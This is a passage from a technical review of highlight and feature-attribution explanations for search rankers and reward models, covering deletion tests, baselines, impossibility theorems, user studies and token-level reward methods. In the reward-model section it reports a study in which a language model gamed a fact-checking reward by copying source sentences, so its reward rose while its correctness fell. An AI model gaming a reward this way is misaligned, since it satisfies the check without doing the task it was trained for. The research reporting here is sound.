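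Huang and Chan repeat the test for a range of values of π. On Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency. The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the altered texts still contain blanks that may never have appeared in the model's training data.

### High scores without showing which source a model used

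Highlights can also pass deletion tests without answering a reader's question. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlights show where a language model got its answer. They gave five models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. For example, a model had learned that the football club Newport County had its headquarters in Newport, but the passage placed them in Ankara. If the model answered "Ankara", it had used the passage, and if it answered "Newport", it had relied on memory. A useful highlight should rank the passage's words higher when the model used the passage.

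Integrated Gradients and attention highlights barely differed between the two cases, although both had scored high on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their top five attributions eliminated only about 9% of the uncertainty about the source. Removing single tokens eliminated about 20%, and MechLight, a new method that shows where one relevant attention head attends, eliminated about 17%.

In a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, Sun concludes that highlights do not necessarily show how a model used its context, despite their high faithfulness. Sun recommends using deletion tests as narrow diagnostics alongside other evidence. Sun and colleagues are less negative in one passage, where they take the better results of token removal and MechLight as a sign that faithfulness and usefulness may be linked.

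The verdict on Integrated Gradients should be treated with some caution. Sun and colleagues used padding tokens as the baseline, which did poorly in tests by Randl and colleagues and by Bastings and colleagues, and they used fewer steps (10) than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. A different baseline and more steps might have given better results. But if this version was poor, it should have scored low on the deletion tests, and it scored high.

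One possible reason is that the highlights often marked words in the question, such as "What" or "Who". Deleting parts of the question can easily change the model's answer, so marking them would produce a high comprehensiveness score without showing whether the model used the passage.

### What a sound test for a ranker would include

A test for a ranker should match the explanation it checks. If the highlight explains a score, the tester should hold the query fixed, alter one document and record the raw score, not a probability. If the highlight explains an order, the tester should remove the same words from every document and rank the list again. In both cases, the tester should try deleting the highlighted words and, separately, keeping only those words. The tester should also check that deleting words marked as negative raises the document's score or rank, and should remove the same amount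 of text for every explanation method.

It should also use at least two removal operators, including one that leaves readable text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* suggests a candidate, which removes a token by averaging the result over all the tokens that could fill its place, weighted by their probability under the language model. Suppose a language model gives "strike" a 30% chance of filling the gap in "rail ___ ends" and some neutral word the other 70%. The toy ranker's average score is then 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9, so removing "strike" lowers the score by 2.1 points instead of 3. This method leaves no gaps in the text, but it understates the effect of predictable words. After "Los", the language model would nearly always put "Angeles" back, so removing "Angeles" would seem to have almost no effect.

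Random words are too weak a baseline for testing a ranker's highlight by deletion. If a passage of 100 tokens contains three query words, a random set of five tokens misses all three 86% of the time. A tool that coloured the query words without running the ranker would therefore beat most random sets on any ranker that matches keywords. A sound test would also compare the highlight with this tool's output, because a highlight that can't beat it may look right without showing how the ranker scored the passage.

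The test itself also needs checking. The tester could start with the nearly exact highlights of BM25, add random errors in steps as Zheng and colleagues did, and see whether the test ranks the versions from least to most error. If it fails on BM25, there is no reason to trust it on a cross-encoder.

It is unclear whether anyone has run a test like this on a ranker. Singh and colleagues measured validity and completeness, but for numerical features. Randl and colleagues' masking test used real words and real retrievers, but it measured scores, not the order of the results. The amount of computation is probably not the obstacle. The test takes 2,040 runs of the ranker for ten documents, with one highlight and 50 random sets per document, two operators and both directions. Nogueira and Cho's cross-encoder needed about as many runs to answer two queries.

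## Is there one correct highlight for a given score?

Deleting "ends" from text A ("rail strike ends") raises its score from 4 to 5. Suppose the toy ranker also added 1 to any text that contains both "strike" and "begins". Replacing "ends" with "begins" would then raise the score from 4 to 6. So "ends" lowers the score by 1 point compared with no word in its place, and by 2 points compared with "begins". Both figures are right, but for different comparisons, and an editor choosing between the two headlines would want the 2-point figure.

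The comparison can also change the attributions of other words. If the Shapley calculation leaves out absent words, text A gets 2 for "rail", 2.5 for "strike" and −0.5 for "ends". If it instead replaces "ends" with "begins" whenever "ends" is absent, the values are 2, 3 and −1. "Strike" gains half a point because adding it before "ends" now adds the new bonus too.

### Five baselines for one document

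The usual baseline for images is a black picture. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, asked what the equivalent would be for a document. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by comparing the activity inside a network on the real input with its activity on a baseline. They kept the query fixed and tried five baseline documents:

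- tokens from outside the ranker's vocabulary
- very common words
- words that are unlikely to occur in the top 1,000 results for the query
- a random document from outside the top 1,000
- a random document from the bottom of the top 1,000

The study explained three neural rankers (DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM) on 50 difficult queries from the news collection Robust04, using the top three documents for each query. It compared two explanations by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across the two. This overlap was below 50% in most cases for all three rankers, but the measure is strict, since two ten-word lists that share six words have an overlap of only 43%.

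One document was an article about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. The query was "cult lifestyles" and the ranker was DRMM. The table shows the first six words of some of the lists.

| Method | Top words |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, tokens outside the vocabulary | cult, followers, black, fraternities, degenerate, sons |
| DeepSHAP, words unlikely in the top results | cult, style, elite, saloon, final, march |
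| DeepSHAP, document from the bottom of the results | cult, numbers, english, college, university, fallouts |
| LIME | cult, style, followers, elite, saloon, student |

In the full lists of ten, the list produced with the baseline from the bottom of the results shares only "cult" with any of the others. It might still be a reasonable answer to the separate question of what sets this article apart from a weaker result for the same query.

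To find the most accurate baseline, Fernando and colleagues used LIME as a stand-in for the truth and counted how many of its top ten words appeared among DeepSHAP's top 50. No baseline was best for every ranker. For DRMM, the overlap ranged from 64% with a document from the bottom of the results as the baseline to 89% with unlikely words. Unlikely words also did best on PACRR-DRMM, but with only 64%. On MatchPyramid, all five baselines scored between 76% and 80%, and unlikely words came fourth. Using DeepSHAP's top 100 words instead made no difference on PACRR-DRMM, probably because that ranker keeps only the strongest matches for each query word and most words get no credit.

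Comparing LIME with DeepSHAP can't show which baseline is right, because LIME measures how the score changes when words are removed, while DeepSHAP measures how it differs from another document's score. LIME's linear model fit the rankers well, with accuracy above 90%, but that is evidence only about the effects of deleting words. The comparison also ignored whether a word counted for or against the document.

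### Baselines for newer rankers

Those three rankers date from 2016 to 2018, before BERT changed the field. The few tests on newer models haven't produced an agreed baseline either.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. They give an example that meets only the first condition, a picture of a microscope altered slightly so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". With that picture as the baseline, traces of the microscope could appear in the highlight of an elephant. A random document has the same problem, because it may score near zero for the query but is still full of words.

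*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) tested the first condition on MonoBERT, a BERT cross-encoder. It measured the average gap between the probabilities of "relevant" and "not relevant" across 1,000 inputs from MS MARCO. A neutral baseline should bring this gap close to 0.

| Input | Gap |
|---|---|
| Real query and passage | 1 |
| Padding tokens throughout | 0.21 |
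| Zero vectors throughout | 0.67 |
| Padding or zeros for the query only | 1 |

They chose padding throughout. But in their 2026 study of three cross-encoders, Vast and colleagues padded only the part of the input they were studying, as Zhan and colleagues had done, and wrote that search still has no obvious baseline. Padding only the query could be a poor choice. If a gap of 1 means that MonoBERT still classified the passages as relevant without a query, the query words' attributions would have to sum to about zero, no matter how much the ranker used those words.

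Padding beat zeros in this test but did worse than zeros in Randl and colleagues' masking test on dense retrievers. The tests use different models and criteria, so neither result refutes the other. The baseline's length also matters. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), which explains language models, a baseline of 100 mask tokens produced an output of 0.07, and one of 100 padding tokens produced 1.12. With a single token of either kind, the output was about 1.4.

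The two conditions may conflict for some rankers. Vast and colleagues suspect that MiniLM scores a passage as relevant unless something counts against it. If so, an input with no signal would get a high score.

*Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) used two baselines, one that padded the query and left the document unchanged, and one that did the reverse. The study also added up attributions over the top 25 documents to explain a whole ranking. In one query about COVID, the word "complications" contributed positively to the match with a single document but was among the negative words for the ranking. There was no standard way to measure the quality of such attributions, so the study relied on close reading of a few examples. Its highlights can't show whether its baselines were better than those used in other work.

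### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six methods to four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, but some of it is error, and a developer who assumes it is all harmless will miss bugs. LIME may have sampled too few altered texts, and DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values. More computation can help distinguish error from real differences between the methods. If two runs of LIME give "strike" different values and the difference shrinks as the number of samples grows, the difference was noise. If LIME and a Shapley method still differ after the values from both have stabilized, they are probably measuring different things.

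### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Two more toy rankers count the word "strike" differently. The first gives a text 1 point for each occurrence. The second gives 3 points for the first occurrence and subtracts 1 for every repeat, to discourage keyword stuffing. A text that contains the word twice scores 2 with both, and each occurrence has a Shapley value of 1, so the highlights are identical. But deleting one occurrence lowers the first ranker's score to 1 and raises the second's to 3. An author who saw only the highlight could not tell whether adding or deleting a "strike" would raise the score.

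Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete (the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (a sum of separate functions can be explained one function at a time). SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. The theorem has two conditions:

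- The feature can vary over some interval around its actual value, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

Suppose a user wants to decide, from the attribution alone, whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. Let the sensitivity be the chance of a right answer when the output falls, and the specificity the chance when it rises, each for the worst possible model. The theorem states that

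specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two chances add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Completeness ties the attribution to the whole change in score between the baseline and the input. A model's score can behave in any way near the input, then rise or fall further away by whatever amount produces the required total. So for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both. In the second toy ranker, for example, the gain of 3 points for the first "strike" hides the loss of 1 for the next.

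This worst-case result doesn't show that highlights of trained models are usually wrong, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting which direction raised the output and at finding the features the output was most sensitive to. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. Every method was near chance on the three image datasets, but the features there were individual pixels, which seldom matter much by themselves.

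None of the datasets contained text, and the theorem doesn't transfer directly to words. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to hold for discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a word has only two, present or absent. Still, the example with "strike" shows that the same problem occurs with words, at least for Shapley values. In a text of two words, a word's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the score on its own and what it adds when the other word is present. Deleting it from the full text can therefore have any effect, whatever its Shapley value, because what it adds on its own can make up the difference.

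The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues' advice is to define the task first and then query the model directly. Suppose the task is to find out whether a feature affects the output at all, and the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature. They give a test that runs the model on n random values of the feature, never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with a probability of

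1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect that matters and δ is the range over which the feature varies. With L at 1, ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Questions about particular edits to a text are much cheaper. Anyone who wants to know whether cutting "ends" would help needs only one more run of the ranker.

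*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, last revised November 2026) reaches a related conclusion. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP explanations are informative about decision trees only if the trees' depth is limited. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but they are if the function's slope and curvature are small enough. The results cover tabular data.

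The toy ranker shows the same contrast. A reader can't work out the scores of all eight subsets of text A from the three Shapley values alone, but could if they also knew that the ranker added a fixed number of points per word, starting from 0. Günther and colleagues argue that the failures arise because a short explanation of one prediction can't determine an arbitrarily complex function, not because the explanation algorithms are at fault. This gives some support to the third view, that the ranker itself should be simple. It also suggests an easier remedy: publishing a highlight together with facts about the ranker, such as how much its score can change when one word changes.

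### Correlated words and retrained rankers

A newer theorem seems to threaten highlights even more directly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Words are often correlated, so it would be easy to conclude that no correct highlight exists. The definitions show otherwise:

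- **Faithful.** The ranking puts one feature above another whenever its attribution in the model is larger.
- **Stable.** The same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a score.

The four-line proof uses correlation between words only to explain why two equally good rankers can rely on different words. Suppose relevant articles nearly always contain both "strike" and "walkout". One training run produces a ranker that relies more on "strike", and another produces an equally good ranker that relies more on "walkout". A complete ranking of the words has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both rankers. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the rankers.

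"Stable" therefore means agreement across separately trained models, and the theorem does not rule out explaining one fixed ranker. Caraker and colleagues write that a ranking for a single model can be both faithful and complete, and that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. The theorem also does not determine which baseline to use, because it takes the attribution method as given.

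The result matters more to a developer who retrains a ranker and expects earlier explanations to still apply. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. These rankings were based on importance averaged over many inputs, but Caraker and colleagues argue that, under an independence assumption, explanations of single inputs vary at least as much on average.

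In their simulations, two features with equal effects and a correlation of 0.7 swapped places between models about half the time. Changing the effects from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.9 stopped the swaps. At a correlation of 0.95, the same change made no difference. The results in between are less clear. At a correlation of 0.9 with the same difference in effects, one table gives a swap rate of 48% and another gives 0%.

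Some researchers recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This is a sensible way to describe what a training procedure tends to learn, but a poor way to tell a searcher why a page came first, because only one of those models produced that ranking.

### Fixing the question

Defenders of attribution methods can accept nearly all of this. Their reply is that a highlight is an answer, and an answer is correct or incorrect only once somebody has fixed the question. Albarelli, Lucchese and colleagues, in *On the Application of a Common Theoretical Explainability Framework in Information Retrieval*, build this into their definition of an explanation, as something that answers a "why question" posed by a user. For "ends" in text A, the toy ranker gives a unique answer to each of these questions:

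| Question about "ends" | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does it add to the score, compared with no word? | −1 |
| What does it add, compared with "begins"? | −2 |
| What is its Shapley share of the score, if absent words are left out? | −0.5 |
| What is its Shapley share, if "begins" replaces it when absent? | −1 |
| What is its Shapley share in whether text A ranks above text B? | 0 |

Sarpong and Commey list five choices that can define an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, what baseline to use, what path to take from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and how to pass credit back through the layers of a network. Not every method needs all five. They consider the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because the methods are based on different choices. RankSHAP and RankingSHAP, for example, use different value functions.

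The reply is right, and it shows that highlights are not arbitrary. Once the question is fixed, a highlight can be wrong. No row of the table allows a positive number for "ends", so a tool that coloured it green would be wrong on all five.

A score alone doesn't determine a highlight, and methods can't avoid this by doing without a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that requiring attributions to add up to the output without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, suppose a ranker gives every text a score of 1. No word affects the score, so every word should get 0, yet the attributions would have to add up to 1.

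Whoever chooses the baseline, the text used for comparison, also has some control over the highlight. Suppose a company would rather not reveal that its ranker penalises "ends". It could explain text A by comparing it with "bus strike ends", which scores 1. Both texts contain "ends", so the word gets an attribution of 0, and "rail" gets all 3 points of the difference. The calculation is exact and the highlight is faithful for that comparison, but a reader who didn't know the baseline would conclude that "ends" had no effect on the score. Publishing the baseline would reveal the problem only to readers who understood how a baseline affects attributions.

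A unique answer may also not address what searchers want to know. Few of them want a word's average contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added to the text. More often they want to know something specific, such as whether a page would still come first without a certain phrase. Answering that usually doesn't require an attribution method, because anyone with access to the ranker can remove the phrase and rank the pages again. Attributions are more useful earlier, when a reader faces a passage of several hundred words and doesn't yet know which of them to ask about.

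## Do highlights help people judge a ranking?

A searcher uses a highlight to decide which page to open, and a developer uses one to decide what to fix. Few of the people who see highlights want to know how the ranker works for its own sake. On the pragmatic view, a highlight should be judged by how well people do such tasks with and without it. By that standard, a highlight that helps people predict the ranker's behaviour better or catch more of its mistakes is good enough, even if it leaves out a lot.

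There are good reasons to hold this position. Every highlight leaves something out, and the reader's task gives a reason to care more about some omissions than others. Exactness alone may not help anyone. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, warn that a faithful explanation can be dangerous if people can't use it, because it may give them a false sense of understanding. The pragmatic claim can also be tested, but only by studies that give people a task instead of asking them whether an explanation looks good.

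### Guessing the ranker's order

Chowdhury and colleagues set such a task to test RankSHAP. They gave each of 30 participants ten sets of five short passages from MS MARCO. Each set came with a bar chart of the words that had supposedly influenced a BERT ranker, with positive words in green and negative ones in red. Participants had to put the passages in the ranker's order and guess the query, which they weren't shown. The attributions in each chart came from one of five methods, chosen at random.

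The table shows how closely the participants' order agreed with the ranker's, first as Kendall's tau and then as the number of correctly ordered pairs of passages. The last column gives GPT-4's score, from 0 to 1, for how similar the guessed query was to the real one.

| Attributions shown | Tau | Correct pairs out of 10 | Similarity of guessed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 6.2 | 0.30 |
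| EXS | 0.43 | 7.2 | 0.48 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.47 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 7.6 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 7.8 | 0.69 |

People who ordered the passages at random would average a tau of 0. Random attributions contain no information about the ranker, so most of the 0.23 must come from the passages and the readers' sense of what is relevant. Chowdhury and colleagues also suspect that participants relied on their preconceptions about the topics.

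In one of their sets, three passages are about how fast cheetahs run, one is about a test of nerves and muscles, and one is about the paper used in heart monitors. A reader can easily guess that the query was about cheetahs. If the ranker put the three cheetah passages on top, a reader who did the same but ordered the passages within each group at random would average a tau of 0.6 without looking at the chart. That is higher than RankSHAP's average over all the sets.

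The study had no group without attribution charts, so we can't tell how much any of the charts helped. Random charts may have misled some readers, and people with no chart might have scored above 0.23. If they had reached 0.40, EXS would have added almost nothing. The better methods do seem to have helped compared with random charts, since a rise from 6.2 to 7.8 correct pairs is substantial.

The differences between the better methods are much less certain. RankSHAP's lead over RankingSHAP is a fifth of a pair per set. Each method had only about 60 orderings, so chance could easily produce a gap this size. Chowdhury and colleagues write that RankSHAP beat the strongest competitor by 19.1%, but that is its lead over Rank-LIME, and its lead over RankingSHAP is 8%. They also report a lead of at least 30.9% on guessing the query, but the scores in the table give 19%.

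Success at the query-guessing task is also poor evidence that a highlight explains the ranker. A tool that coloured the query words without running the ranker would probably beat all five methods, because it would show people the answer.

### Ratings and results on search pages

Other studies of search engines asked people what they thought of the explanations. According to Anand and colleagues, Polley and colleagues compared EXS, which adapts LIME to rankers, with ExDocS, a search system that reranks documents using interpretable features. The two systems did about equally well on completeness and transparency. Users rated ExDocS as more interpretable, but it ranked documents less well. Since the two systems use different rankers, the ratings don't isolate the effect of the explanations. A higher interpretability rating also doesn't show that users understood the system better.

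The master's thesis *Investigating the Explainability Potentials of the Deep Relevance Matching Model* (Chios, 2020) collected both ratings and results. It added two elements to an ordinary page of search results from the neural ranker DRMM. A doughnut chart showed how much weight the ranker gave each query word, and a small picture of each document showed where its best-matching passage was. The ordinary page already displayed that passage under each title, with the query words in bold.

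The 22 participants each saw the top five results for six queries, three with the new elements and three without. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they could understand why the search engine had returned the results and whether they could tell which were useful. They also ticked the results they thought were relevant, and Chios compared their choices with existing relevance labels. Precision is the share of ticked results that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant results that they ticked.

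| Measure | Ordinary page | Page with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Can see why the results came up | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Can tell which results are useful | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Precision | 53% | 59% |
| Recall | 62% | 75% |

Both ratings rose significantly, but the gains in precision and recall were not significant (p = 0.82 and p = 0.50). Participants felt better able to pick out useful results, but the study did not show that they were. It was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain, especially in recall.

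This tests the pragmatic claim better than reordering passages does, because only 9 of the 30 results were relevant, which gave participants many of the ranker's mistakes to catch.

The explanations weren't obviously unfaithful. This version of DRMM scores a document by its best passage alone, so the marked passage did determine the score, and the weights in the doughnut chart enter the score directly. But the weights depend only on the query, so the chart is the same for all five results and can't explain why one page ranks above another. Apart from the weights, the new elements showed readers only where in the document the extract came from, which may be why they helped so little.

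### How readers misread highlights

A highlight can also fail because people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with words shaded in red. The workers had no training phase. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to an AI system that judged sentiment. One worker's comment indicates that the instructions had explained that redder words had more influence.

 

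Schuff and colleagues chose the shades at random, so a word's shade was unrelated to its length or meaning. If people rated long words as more important than short ones with the same shade, the difference had to come from the reader.

The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should, but other things affected them too:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
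- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, probably because readers thought those words ought to matter for sentiment.
- The same shade got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences.

Some comments show readers overruling the highlight. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why a full stop would matter.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new participants and real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Strongly positive or negative words had a significant effect only in the original study.

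They also tried two corrections. Bar charts, which give every word the same space, removed the effect of word length. The second correction used the earlier ratings to lighten words that people were likely to overrate and darken those they were likely to underrate. It removed the drift over time but introduced a different distortion from word length. Most other effects remained under both corrections. Chowdhury and colleagues' bar charts therefore probably avoided the word-length problem, but not readers' tendency to substitute their own opinions.

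*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the shade of one word changes how people rate the words next to it. The study had 100 participants and 150 sentences from Wikipedia, with random shades in one experiment and SHAP values in another. With random shades, people rated a word closer to the shade of the word on its left when the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect. With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so a designer couldn't easily correct for them.

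This matters for rankers because queries often contain phrases. If a highlight showed "rail" in a pale shade and "strike" in a dark one, readers might underrate "strike" even though its shade was right. However, both studies measured how important people thought a word was, not whether they made worse decisions. Both also used a single colour, so they don't show how people read words such as "ends" that lower a score.

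### Highlights that help without explaining a model

Some highlights improve people's work without explaining a model. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) studied highlights that warn readers about hallucinations, which are claims that an AI system's sources contradict or don't support. Twelve people read AI answers about fictional companies and took multiple-choice quizzes on the facts. They could open the source documents but had only five minutes per answer. GPT-5 had labelled each sentence in the answers as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

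| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlight | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

Highlighting in two colours cut the share of wrong answers by about 43% compared with no highlighting. Adding explanations did not measurably reduce errors further, although the study was too small to rule out a benefit. Participants still tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. They also opened the sources less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for two colours alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some people may have read the explanation instead of checking the source.

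These highlights helped readers because GPT-5's labels were mostly right, matching the intended ones for 96.5% of sentences. To test the effect of wrong labels, Kamei and colleagues gave the same people 20 more answers and flipped the labels on half of them. Readers were 90.0% accurate with the normal labels and 78.6% accurate with the flipped ones, about the same as with no highlight in the main experiment. The flipped labels were on different answers, which may have been harder, so this is only preliminary evidence that wrong highlights do harm.

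Naveed and colleagues compared word highlights with text written by a language model, both meant to explain why a system had marked a product review as fake or genuine. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for a model's output back through its layers to the words. The 166 participants preferred the written explanations on all six measures, including trust, understandability and help with decisions. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers mean a preference for the written explanations, the averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

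Several of these measures were almost perfectly correlated, so they may mostly reflect a single overall preference. Nobody measured whether participants became better at spotting fake reviews. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that word highlights are at a disadvantage in this task because fake and genuine reviews use much the same words. Highlights might do better with a ranker that relies heavily on matching query words.

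The larger problem is that nothing ties the written explanations to what the classifier computed. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews and built a prompt from the answers. The prompt asks a language model to make its own classification of the review and give human-like reasons. A second prompt asks it to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Neither prompt includes the classifier's attributions.

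In one example, the reviewer had bought a toy for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. The explanation described this as a contradiction, although a parent could have done both. Naveed and colleagues recognise the danger that an explanation can be persuasive without being securely connected to the model. They recommend testing whether an explanation is consistent with the model and whether people can use it to justify or contest a decision.

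### When usefulness is enough

When a task is about the texts rather than the ranker, a highlight can be judged by its usefulness instead of its faithfulness. Someone looking for a fact in a long page needs a highlight that marks the right sentence, whether or not that sentence affected the page's rank. A developer can test such a highlight by measuring how quickly and accurately people find the fact. Asking people how useful the highlight seems is a poor substitute, since ratings did not match results in either Chios's study or Kamei and colleagues' experiment.

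Whether highlights help people predict a ranker's behaviour is harder to test, because readers can often predict it using their own judgement. In the toy example, a tool that coloured only the query words would help people predict that "rail strike ends" ranks above "rail timetable". It would not help them predict that "rail strike" ranks above "rail strike ends", because both contain the same query words, but a highlight with "ends" in red would. A good prediction test therefore needs cases where common sense gives the wrong answer, a group that sees no highlight, and another that sees only the query words coloured.

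Highlights need to be faithful when someone wants to find a fault in the ranker, contest its decision or edit a text to raise its rank, even if they are already useful for other tasks. Suppose a ranker puts longer pages first, and a tool highlights the query words. Searchers might find relevant passages faster and rate the tool highly, but an auditor would not learn that length determines the ranking, and an author who added more query words would be changing the wrong thing. Highlights that match people's expectations may still be unfaithful, since Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between this agreement and their measure of faithfulness.

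Researchers could plant a fault in a ranker and count how many people find it with each kind of highlight. This would also show whether people believe a faithful highlight when it looks odd. For example, if the ranker relied on full stops and the highlight marked one in red, a reader who dismissed it as unimportant would miss the fault.

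## Highlights on the reward models that train language models

Developers read highlights on reward models to look for faults, as they would with any ranker. They also feed the highlights to training algorithms to indicate which tokens of an answer contributed to the reward. An unfaithful highlight may then directly change what a language model learns, because a training algorithm can't disregard an odd-looking highlight the way a person can.

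### How a reward model learns, and how its errors spread

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain how a reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit each answer's score r to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

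If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. Training minimises the negative log of the probability given to the answer people chose. This loss is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a less likely choice changes the model more.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so the training data don't determine where zero falls on the scale. Christian and colleagues ran ten reward models on the same prompt, and the models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. A negative score therefore doesn't by itself mean that an answer is bad.

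Developers next train a language model to write answers that score highly. The language model learns only from the scores, not from the human choices behind them, so it also learns whatever behavior the scores reward by mistake. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives an example, although its reward came from an automatic fact checker instead of human preferences. The checker rewarded sentences that the source documents supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check, so the model could easily earn the reward by copying. Training raised the reward to 98.9, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and the exact-match score for correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A perfectly faithful highlight would not have prevented this, because the copied sentences did earn the reward.

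### Giving each token its own reward

Ordinary training gives one reward to a whole answer. If a 500-token answer has one bad sentence, the algorithm needs many more answers to locate the problem. Several methods use attributions to speed this up.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, last revised in October 2026, call their method P2T. It starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning. They define a token's influence as the fall in the step's reward R when a padding token replaces it. To save computation, P2T estimates this from the gradient:

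Iᵢ ≈ ∇ᵢR · (eᵢ − e_pad)

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, e_pad is the padding token's embedding, and ∇ᵢR is the gradient of the reward with respect to eᵢ. The estimate assumes the reward changes linearly between the two embeddings, so it can miss an important token if the reward has saturated. Wu and colleagues do not report checking the estimate against real replacements.

P2T then gives each token a reward of

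R + η × R × |Iᵢ| / Σ|Iⱼ|

where the sum covers the tokens of the step and η is 0.5. The absolute values drop the sign. When a step is wrong and R is negative, the most influential token gets the heaviest penalty, even if it was the one that kept the score from being lower still.

Wu and colleagues added these rewards to GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and encourages those that score above the group's average. With GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% on seven maths benchmarks. The average was 50.6% when every token received the reward of its step, and 53.8% with P2T.

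Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, work on tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice. A judge model reads the answer and outputs "True" or "False" for each criterion on a list, and each criterion that the answer meets earns w points. The judge is a frozen copy of the language model from before training. The method takes the gradient of the log probability of the judge's verdict and multiplies it by each token's embedding, which gives a signed attribution bₜ. It then turns the attributions into shares with the softmax function:

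shareₜ = exp(bₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(bₖ / τ)

The constant τ controls how concentrated the shares are, and each token's reward is its share times w. An exponential is always positive, so a token that counted against the verdict gets a small positive share instead of a negative one. Tokens get negative rewards only from criteria that describe faults and carry negative points.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after GRPO and 44.5 after Grad2Reward. A larger model did the grading.

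Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, use attributions from LIME and SHAP. They also apply a softmax, and then give each token

w₁ × shareᵢ × r + w₂ × r

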